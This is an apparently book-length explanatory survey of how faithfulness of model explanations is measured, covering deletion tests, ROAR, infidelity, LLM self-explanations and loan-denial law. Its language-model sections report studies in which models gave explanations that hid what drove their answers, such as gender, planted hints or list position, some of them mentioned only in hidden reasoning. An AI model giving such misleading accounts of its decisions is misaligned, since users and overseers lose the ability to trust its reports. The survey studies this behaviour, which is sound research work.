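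The two measures also conflict on real data. DeYoung and colleagues scored each explanation method at several lengths, from the top 1 percent of words to the top 50 percent, and compared the averages with those for randomly chosen words. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that control how much it draws on each word, did better than random words on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487), where lower is better. LIME did better than random words on both, scoring 0.437 on comprehensiveness and 0.389 on sufficiency.

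On movie reviews, attention agreed best with the passages that people had marked as evidence. But removing the words LIME picked lowered the model's predicted probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for the words attention picked. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's point that agreement with human reasons measures plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues said the right way to measure faithfulness was an open question and chose not to favor any one measure.

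### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed removing pixels gradually, in the order the saliency map ranks them, and plotting the model's probability for the class against the share of pixels removed. A good map should make the curve fall early, so a small area under it is better. Insertion works the other way round, adding pixels in order of importance, and a large area is better. With n steps, both areas are roughly averages:

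deletion = 1/(n + 1) × Σ s(x without the top k)

insertion = 1/(n + 1) × Σ s(only the top k)

where k runs from 0 to n. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on human opinion, since a network may recognise a car partly by the road under it.

In the loan example, removing D, Q, H and U in that order takes the score from 3.5 to 0.5, −2, −6 and −6, an average of −2 including the starting score. The narrow version of LIME gives the order H, U, D, Q. Removing the features in that order takes the score from 3.5 to −0.5, −0.5, −3.5 and −6, an average of −1.4. The order that starts with delinquency is therefore better over the whole curve, but the LIME order gets the applicant approved after one removal instead of two.

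The tester also has to decide what to put in place of a missing pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues found that an oval region pasted onto a plain background may look like a balloon to the network, so for insertion they start from a blurred copy of the picture. For deletion they use a constant colour instead, because a good network can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that are more spread out. The paper prefers deletion because the first deletion steps, which matter most, stay close to the original image.

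### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing pixels, like shuffling features, creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. If the model's confidence then drops sharply, the cause may be the unfamiliar blank area rather than the loss of important pixels.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68 percent of ordinary test images correctly, but only 0.5 percent after they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant. A new network trained on images altered in the same way got 63.53 percent right, so most of the information was still there but the original network couldn't use it.

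They therefore proposed ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method under test.
2. Replace the top t percent with the average colour, for t from 10 to 90.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting, and measure their average accuracy.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing random pixels. A better method should cause a larger loss.

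One check used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that deliberately put the useless features first. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until 75 percent of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

On three large image collections, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a map, did far better. SmoothGrad, which differs from SmoothGrad-Squared only in that it doesn't square the values before averaging, did no better than random.

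These results are weaker evidence against the explanations than they seem, because ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the explanation. In the postcode example, if an auditor removes postcode and retrains, the new model can make the same decisions from income, so postcode looks unimportant even if the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem with redundant features and recommended testing at several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once every feature carrying the same information is removed.

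Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If the removed region is shaped like a bird, the hole can still reveal the bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is, in both ROAR and a later alternative, ROAD. So it is hard to know how much of the winners' success came from better explanations.

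A developer who controls the training can avoid the problem by training the model on inputs with parts missing. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effect of altering the input, within a stated tolerance, and the training covered such alterations. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked words, so a masked word is an ordinary input for it. This makes removal tests more meaningful for new models of this kind, but an auditor can't apply this training method to a model that a lender or hospital already uses.

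### A test case in breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) studied how much these choices matter for a medical model that classifies MRI scans of single breasts as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The model is a *vision transformer*, which cuts each slice of the scan into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. The dataset had 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing.

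They tested seven kinds of saliency map by deletion and insertion in steps of 5 percent. For deletion, they replaced patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which makes the model skip a patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for a random order and three of the methods.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
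| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All the methods performed close to random with black patches. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random in that test, but the same maps clearly beat random with attention masking. The black and white values were outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so even a few such patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were placed.

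Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the top-ranked method switched between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention across layers with gradients. That evidence is weaker, because the differences between the two methods are smaller than the statistical uncertainty. This includes the difference over the first 30 percent of removals, where Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead (0.110 against 0.117).

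Methods are also hard to compare because some explain a particular diagnosis, while others produce a single map for the scan whatever the diagnosis. To make the comparison fair, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the diagnosis-specific maps over all three classes. With attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for deletion in random order, so much of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from explaining a specific diagnosis.

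They recommend attention masking for transformers, separate comparisons for the two types of map, and a quantitative test before anyone interprets a map clinically. Most of the diagnosis-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their test results differed considerably, so a doctor couldn't have picked the most faithful map by eye. They say patch size can also affect the results, but they didn't vary it. The study covers one task and one model, which was right on only 57 percent of the test scans. A faithful map should describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one, but the methods could rank differently on a stronger model.

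### Predicting how the score will change

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the list of features that an explanation names. An attribution also gives each feature a number, and one can test whether those numbers predict what the model does. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the attribution and I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. I·φ is the predicted change in the score, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

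On the loan model, the Shapley values against a clean file are D 3, Q 2.5, H 2 and U 2, and the gradient values are 3, 2.5, 4 and 4. If the tester removes only utilization, the score falls by 4, so the gradient value is right and the Shapley value is 2 too low. If the tester removes all four features, the score falls by 9.5. The Shapley values sum to 9.5, and the gradient values sum to 13.5.

| Features removed at a time | Infidelity of the Shapley values | Infidelity of the gradient |
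| --- | --- | --- |
| one | 2 | 0 |
| two | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| three | 2 | 8 |
| all four | 0 | 16 |

Whether the gradient is perfect or badly wrong therefore depends on how many features the tester removes. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on how the tester changes the input. For very small changes to one feature, it is the gradient. For replacing the whole input with a reference, it is any attribution that adds up to the full difference in the model's output, such as Integrated Gradients. For a particular weighting of feature subsets, it is the Shapley values.

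Yeh and colleagues treated this flexibility as an advantage, because a tester can choose changes that make sense for the data. For images, they suggested removing square patches rather than single pixels, since a missing pixel's neighbours usually reveal what it contained. They also measured *sensitivity*, the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. Low sensitivity is desirable, but it can't be the only goal, because an explanation identical for every input would get a perfect score.

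### Models with a known answer

One way to find out which test to trust is to try the tests on a model whose true explanation is already known. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) describes an early example with 1,000 artificial cases. Each has four features and a label computed as their weighted sum, so the weights serve as the true explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* similarly uses pictures with several objects, where the experimenter decides which object determines the label.

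This kind of planted answer can be wrong if the model learns from the data, because the model may have learned a different rule from the one that produced the labels. Both rules may fit equally well, as the income surrogate did in the postcode example. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) avoided this problem in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* by using a decision tree, which reaches its output through a visible series of yes-or-no questions. They derived explanations with perfect fidelity from the tree and checked whether existing measures gave them perfect scores. None did on two data sets of 52,000 images each. Even the best measure was 30 percent off, and they concluded that current measures are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

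The result is serious, but some of the 30 percent may not be measurement error. Even a fully visible model, like the loan formula, allows more than one defensible attribution, and a measure based on one of them will give the others lower scores.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) asks for less. It defines the *diagnosticity* of a measure F as

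D(F) = P(F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

In practice, v is a random explanation and u comes from a real method, so the experimenter needs to assume only that real methods are usually better than chance. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that comprehensiveness and sufficiency were the most diagnostic measures. This is a good reason to prefer them to measures that can't distinguish a random explanation from a real one, but it doesn't help to choose between two sensible explanations. For the loan applicant, these two measures favour different pairs of reasons.

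### Three choices behind each test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of these tests share a three-part structure. The tester chooses *comparisons*, which are altered inputs to set against the original. An *assessment* specifies which model responses count in the explanation's favour. *Aggregation* combines the assessments into a single number. The researchers rebuilt eight existing measures in this form and showed that each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

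| Measure | Comparisons | Response that counts in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | chosen changes to the input | the score changes by the predicted amount |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | larger predicted changes go with larger actual ones |
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | the score falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | top-ranked regions replaced with random values, a growing number at a time | the score falls early |
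| Prediction gap, important features | noise added to top-ranked features | the score changes, up or down |
| Sufficiency | only named features kept | the score stays high |
| Insertion | top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | the score rises early |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | noise added to all the other features | the score hardly changes |

Faithfulness correlation combines its comparisons by calculating a correlation, while the other seven take an average. This choice can affect the result. When a tester removes two features at a time from the loan file, the Shapley values and the gradient tie on infidelity, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes across the same six pairs is 0.45 for the Shapley values and −0.34 for the gradient. The gradient is exactly right for five of the pairs, but it predicts the largest change for removing H and U together,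 which actually produces the smallest.

Shanklin and colleagues also constructed a model with four features for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different one of three attributions first. The attribution with an infidelity of zero ranks last on the other two measures. The model is *monotone*, meaning that adding a feature never lowers the score, so the measures can conflict even when a model behaves normally.

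Disagreement of this kind could arise because people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do with fairness. They might instead agree on what to measure but make different measurement errors. Or they might share the general idea of faithfulness but differ over what a particular explanation is meant to convey about the model, which Shanklin and colleagues think is the main cause. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and nobody can check whether a statement is accurate without knowing what it means. "Delinquency and utilization" could mean that the score depends heavily on these two features, or that these two are enough to produce it. In the loan example, the features account for much of the score but aren't enough for a refusal. On this view, faithfulness is *incompletely specified* until somebody chooses a meaning, and that choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

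Shanklin and colleagues' argument is less secure where they rule out rival ideas of faithfulness. They do so partly because all eight measures rely on the same evidence, the model's scores for original and altered inputs, but their framework includes only measures that use this evidence. It excludes ROAR and scrambling the weights because both change the model. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject all eight measures. Shanklin and colleagues mention that such a view is possible, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and lists of features.

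### One right test, or none

Some researchers still hope to find the best measure, including those working on diagnosticity, while others doubt that any measure is good enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites experiments in which popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two tests of language models' written explanations disagreed in nearly half of the cases on one set of questions. Shanklin and colleagues cite work questioning whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects.

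The loan example supports Shanklin and colleagues against both camps. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency figures are exact, and every altered file describes an applicant who could exist. The two measures therefore disagree because they test different things, and better measurement can't remove the disagreement.

The sceptics have a stronger case for images. In the breast MRI study, the maps and the question stayed the same, but whether the maps beat a random order depended largely on whether the test used black patches or attention masking. Black patches seem more like a poor way to measure faithfulness than a test of a different but equally legitimate meaning of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement could be a matter of either meaning or measurement, depending on the setting.

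If the right test depends on the purpose, somebody has to choose it. Bordt and colleagues' warning about interested parties applies to that choice too. A lender that picked its test after seeing the results could defend either "delinquency and inquiries" by sufficiency or "delinquency and utilization" by comprehensiveness. A regulator could prevent this by requiring lenders to state in advance what their reasons mean, which comparisons they will use and what result would count as a failure.

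## Language models that explain their own decisions

A lender can also describe the credit file to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. The reply might be "Refused, because of a past delinquency and many recent inquiries." LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers from a model's outputs by a fixed rule, but here the language model generates the reasons itself, and nothing guarantees that they match what led to its decision.

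A language model's explanations of its decisions usually sound sensible, because the model learned to write from human text, which is full of explanations. Written explanations can also describe relationships that a list of numbers can't, for instance that a short credit history mattered only because credit utilization was high.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example of explanations that omit a factor that influenced the decision. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

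### Reasons written before and after the answer

Each piece of text a language model generates depends on the text before it, so reasoning written before the answer, called a *chain of thought*, can influence the answer. A justification written afterwards can't have influenced it, though it may still correctly describe what did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision. If a lender reruns an old case with a request for reasons, the model may give reasons for a different decision from the original one.

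Even reasoning written before the answer may have little influence on it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted or reworded models' chains of thought, and the models could still reach the correct answer (described in Young, 2026, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*). Boppana and colleagues (2026) examined activity inside the network and found that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The reasoning in these pairs was 96 percent as similar as in pairs with the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

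Many recent models write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user. Young compared the two texts in 12 openly available models on multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. The table covers the 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Where the response mentioned the hint | Share of responses |
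| --- | --- |
| only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| in both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| in neither | 11.8% |
| only in the answer | 0.5% |

In two-thirds of these cases, a user who saw only the answer would find no mention of the hint. The share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

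These figures are rough. Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons and are more likely to appear in longer texts. Some models would presumably have given the same wrong answer without the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automatic methods of judging the same responses gave rates of faithful reasoning of 69.7 and 82.6 percent.

A model's reasoning can also omit influences that researchers did not plant. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would this change your answer?* that Qwen3-8B, when asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

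### Details that change the answer but not the explanation

The nurse example follows a test that Turpin and colleagues developed in 2023. According to Matton and colleagues, Turpin's group took ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups and added weak evidence that could make either person a slightly more plausible choice. Some models then cited this evidence to justify answers that a stereotype had influenced.

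Matton and colleagues turned this into a general method that doesn't require knowing the bias in advance:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's vital signs, and writes versions of the question with one concept removed or changed.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The *effect* of a concept C on question x is the average of D(P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x)) over the versions x′ that alter C. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
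3. The second model counts how often the explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer.
4. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these rates. It is 1 if the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects.

The table shows two of their cases. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. The other asks for the best long-term treatment for a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food.

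| Model | Concept | Effect | Explanations that mention it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | the men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | what each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | the patient's mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | her vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

An unmentioned influence can be well intended. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" to the bake sale question and explained that the question was ambiguous. The question was just as ambiguous without the information about wealth, but GPT-4o then frequently chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which the explanations never mention.

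On the social questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. With only 30 questions of each type, the uncertainty is too large to rank the models. A high score isn't necessarily reassuring, since GPT-3.5 hid social bias more often than GPT-4o did.

Changing one concept at a time can also score an explanation unfairly. In the loan example, short history, high utilization and the delinquency are together enough for a refusal, but clearing the delinquency alone doesn't change the refusal. The delinquency would therefore have no measured effect, and an explanation that mentioned it would score lower.

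### Predicting the model's answers from its explanations

If an explanation describes a decision correctly, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this with

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the share of altered cases for which an observer correctly predicts the model's answer after seeing only the original case and the model's answer to it. A₁ is the share when the observer also sees the explanation. A gain of 1 means the explanation allows perfect prediction, and a negative gain means it makes the observer's predictions less accurate.

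Suppose an observer knows that the lender in the loan example refused the applicant, and has to predict the decision for four files that each remove one of the applicant's problems. The lender would refuse two of them and approve two. An observer who has no explanation and expects every decision to stay the same gets two right. An observer who reads "short history combined with high utilization" can get all four right, a gain of 1. One who reads "past delinquency and many inquiries" may expect that removing either of those problems would lead to approval and that removing any other would not, which makes all four predictions wrong and the gain −1.

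Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used seven data sets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Each data set supplied 1,000 pairs of cases, one original and one altered. Except in the moral dilemmas, both cases came from real data and differed in at most two features. Five language models served as observers.

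Explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The gain was largest for diabetes (42.8 percent on average) and smallest for the moral dilemmas (6.0 percent). Models don't always give the same answer twice, which limits the possible gain. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6 percent and the highest possible was 77.8 percent.

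Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were *highly misleading*, meaning they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

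In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the altered case had a different education level or occupation, but not when it had a different sex, race or age. Hiding bias therefore didn't seem to be the main reason for them.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the models' own explanations produced larger gains than the replacements, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers see this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacements still produced gains of 28.0 to 33.2 percent, compared with 30.2 to 35.9 percent for the originals, so about nine-tenths of the benefit came from things another capable model could have written about the same decision.

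A large gain doesn't prove that the explanation names the right feature. In the earlier postcode example, a North applicant with $70,000 and a South applicant with $30,000 differ in both postcode and income, so an explanation that attributes the decisions to income predicts both correctly even though the lender uses only postcode. Drawing the altered cases from real data makes them realistic, but the data may not include an applicant who could reveal this error.

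The choice of observer matters too. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied a related test and found that language models acting as observers seemed mostly to solve the task themselves, so explanations made little difference. Subtracting the observer's accuracy without explanations keeps explanations from getting credit for what the observer can solve alone, but a good explanation will still look useless if the observer ignores it.

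Karvonen and colleagues got a less encouraging result on open-ended tasks. They ran models on real user conversations, picked out unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a function's outputs in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain behaviour of this kind. The explanations didn't help any of five observers, who predicted the effects of edits just as well from the conversation alone.

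These tasks were harder because the pipeline selected surprising behaviour. A lender's routine decisions probably resemble the tabular data sets more closely. But people are most likely to ask for an explanation when a decision surprises them.

Training helped Qwen3.5-397B with a narrower task, predicting whether a given edit would change its behaviour. After about 40,000 examples, it predicted these changes about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that read the same conversations. Training it to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they confidently claimed that specific edits would change its behaviour when often they would not. Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of special self-knowledge. When they trained two small models on the same data about one of them, that model predicted its own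 behaviour no better than the other did.

### Asking for the smallest change that would flip the decision

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can supply their own counterfactual explanations. They built three data sets, each containing every combination of values for two to four features. One, for example, covers all 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol within set ranges. They ran seven models on every case, which let them find the smallest change that would flip each answer. They then asked each model to propose a change that would flip its answer, and ran the model on the changed case in a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) had found that leaving the original answer in the conversation strongly affects the new one.

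When the request didn't mention the size of the change, the proposed changes nearly always worked but were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but overshot the smallest sufficient change by 16 percent of the data's full span for income, 42 percent for house prices and 50 percent for heart disease. When asked to change a house to raise its predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46 percent of the time. This is like telling the loan applicant to fix all four problems when lowering utilization would be enough.

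When asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one that was too small to alter the decision, like telling the loan applicant to clear only the delinquency. The average success rate on the income data fell from 97 to 36 percent. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32 percent of cases on any data set.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Unstable answers didn't explain them, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, because 91.4 percent of its failed changes also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Trouble measuring distance didn't explain them either, since o3 always identified the nearest of four cases. But in 30 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 70B, they found no attempt to predict its own answer, and it wrote about the threshold as if it belonged to another model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success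 rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. They suspect that standard training doesn't encourage this skill, which fits Karvonen and colleagues' later success in training models for it.

The results look better for ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change their own classifications. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. However, changing a review's classification may require little self-knowledge, because replacing "terrible" with "great" would change almost any model's answer. The study also measured how close each edit stayed to the original, but didn't test whether a smaller edit would have worked.

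One of their prompts asked models to identify the key evidence before editing it. This made the explanations more plausible, because the edits more closely matched the evidence people had marked, but less faithful, because the edits flipped the model's answer less often.

### Altered cases and demographic details in medicine

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. Each model had to make a small, realistic change to the patient's case that would make a specified different answer correct, and then answer the new question. In one successful attempt, MedGemma increased a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct dose of the blood thinner heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

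Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3 percent) were valid. In 385 of the 672 failures, the change did not reverse the model's answer. In another 175, the model changed too much, and in 104 it restated the target answer instead of changing the clinical facts. The remaining 8 had formatting errors.

A second test put a short description of the patient's age, race and sex in front of the original question. Each model answered six such versions of every question, and the last column shows how often its answer differed from the one it gave without the description.

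| Model | Correct answers | Valid changes to the case | Answers that changed with a demographic description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% | 59.3% |

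The results for DeepSeek's model show that accuracy and the ability to construct a valid change do not always go together. But the target was the first option that differed from the model's original answer, and some questions may have no small change that would make that option correct. Software assessed whether the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked its assessments.

The demographic figures are harder to interpret. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues report that 1,097 of 5,400 answers changed, or 20.3 percent, but the rates in the table average 36 percent, even though every model had the same number of comparisons. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, and the paper doesn't report how often an answer changes when the same question is repeated. Some prompts contradicted themselves, such as one that introduced a 45-year-old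 white male and then described a 25-year-old woman. The answers were clearly unstable, but the study can't show how much of this was due to race or sex.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues state that they don't report a causal-faithfulness score. Neither test checks whether an explanation names what produced the answer. A model could change its answer because of a patient's sex and say so, which would be a faithful explanation even though the decision might be medically wrong. Another model could explain its answer correctly but fail to rewrite the case.

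### The optimistic and pessimistic readings

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible. An explanation that correctly identifies blood pressure as a factor can help an observer predict the model's decision in many cases, even if it doesn't show how far blood pressure would have to fall to change the decision. The optimistic evidence also concerns averages, which could help a hospital choose between models. But a patient with a single explanation can't tell whether it is misleading, so the pessimistic reading seems closer to the truth for that patient.

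It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more informative explanations, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues found no clear trend among proprietary models. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its skill at finding small changes. The newest models whose own explanations these studies tested, such as Qwen3.5-397B, are from early 2026, and stronger ones are now in use.

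Developers can instead restrict what an explanation may mention. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads pain and emotion from faces. The system ties each facial movement in its text to a variable used in the prediction, so removing the variable also removes the movement from the explanation. Text that the language model generated freely was unfaithful.

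Without such a link, a written explanation is best treated as a hypothesis. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. But a lender can still run a changed file to check a claim about what would have led to approval, as with any other model. Because the answers can vary, the lender should run the file several times, each in a new conversation. This check works even if the model has no self-knowledge.

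## Loan denials: what the law requires and what applicants receive

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, long before most of them used machine learning. The applicant in the worked example would therefore receive an *adverse action notice* stating the lender's reasons. It might list two or three in a few words each, without the formula or the threshold.

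### What US lenders have to state

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to disclose the "principal reasons" for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no number in its official interpretation, but it considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders must therefore state faithfully what mattered, but they don't have to say what would have changed the decision. They also don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "high utilization" is enough, without a figure.

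A reason that is only close to the real one doesn't satisfy the rule. An appendix to the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, warns lenders against just ticking the nearest reason on a standard form. A lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". In the earlier postcode example, an income rule reproduces all of the lender's past decisions, but the lender couldn't give low income as its reason because its model never used income. Shanklin and colleagues point out that, for scoring systems, the official interpretation also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason.

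According to the legislative history they cite, Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to educate applicants so they could improve their applications or correct errors. A single short list may not do both. To reveal discrimination, it has to include whatever the model used, even things nobody can change, but an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know what to work on.

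The CFPB said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew the circulars in 2025 along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal changed neither the statute nor the official interpretation, so a lender still can't excuse an inaccurate reason by saying its model is complex.

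A larger change came on 22 April 2026, with a CFPB rule that removed the *effects test* from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could break the law by using a neutral criterion that disproportionately excluded a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026. The CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists adverse action notification as a topic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considered it unclear whether courts would accept the agency's reading of the Act (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement*). The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, argues that the rule guts the agency's fair lending enforcement (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*).

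Bordt and colleagues advised examiners to ignore explanations and compare approval rates between groups. If the CFPB's reading stands, unequal rates won't be enough to prove a violation of the Act, though they may still help show intent. Examiners will then have to rely more on the lender's actual reasons, which are harder to establish.

### What European lenders have to explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Where such decisions are allowed, Article 22 gives people the right to express their point of view and contest the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the Court of Justice of the EU read "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bureau's score can therefore fall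 under Article 22 even if another company formally refuses the customer.

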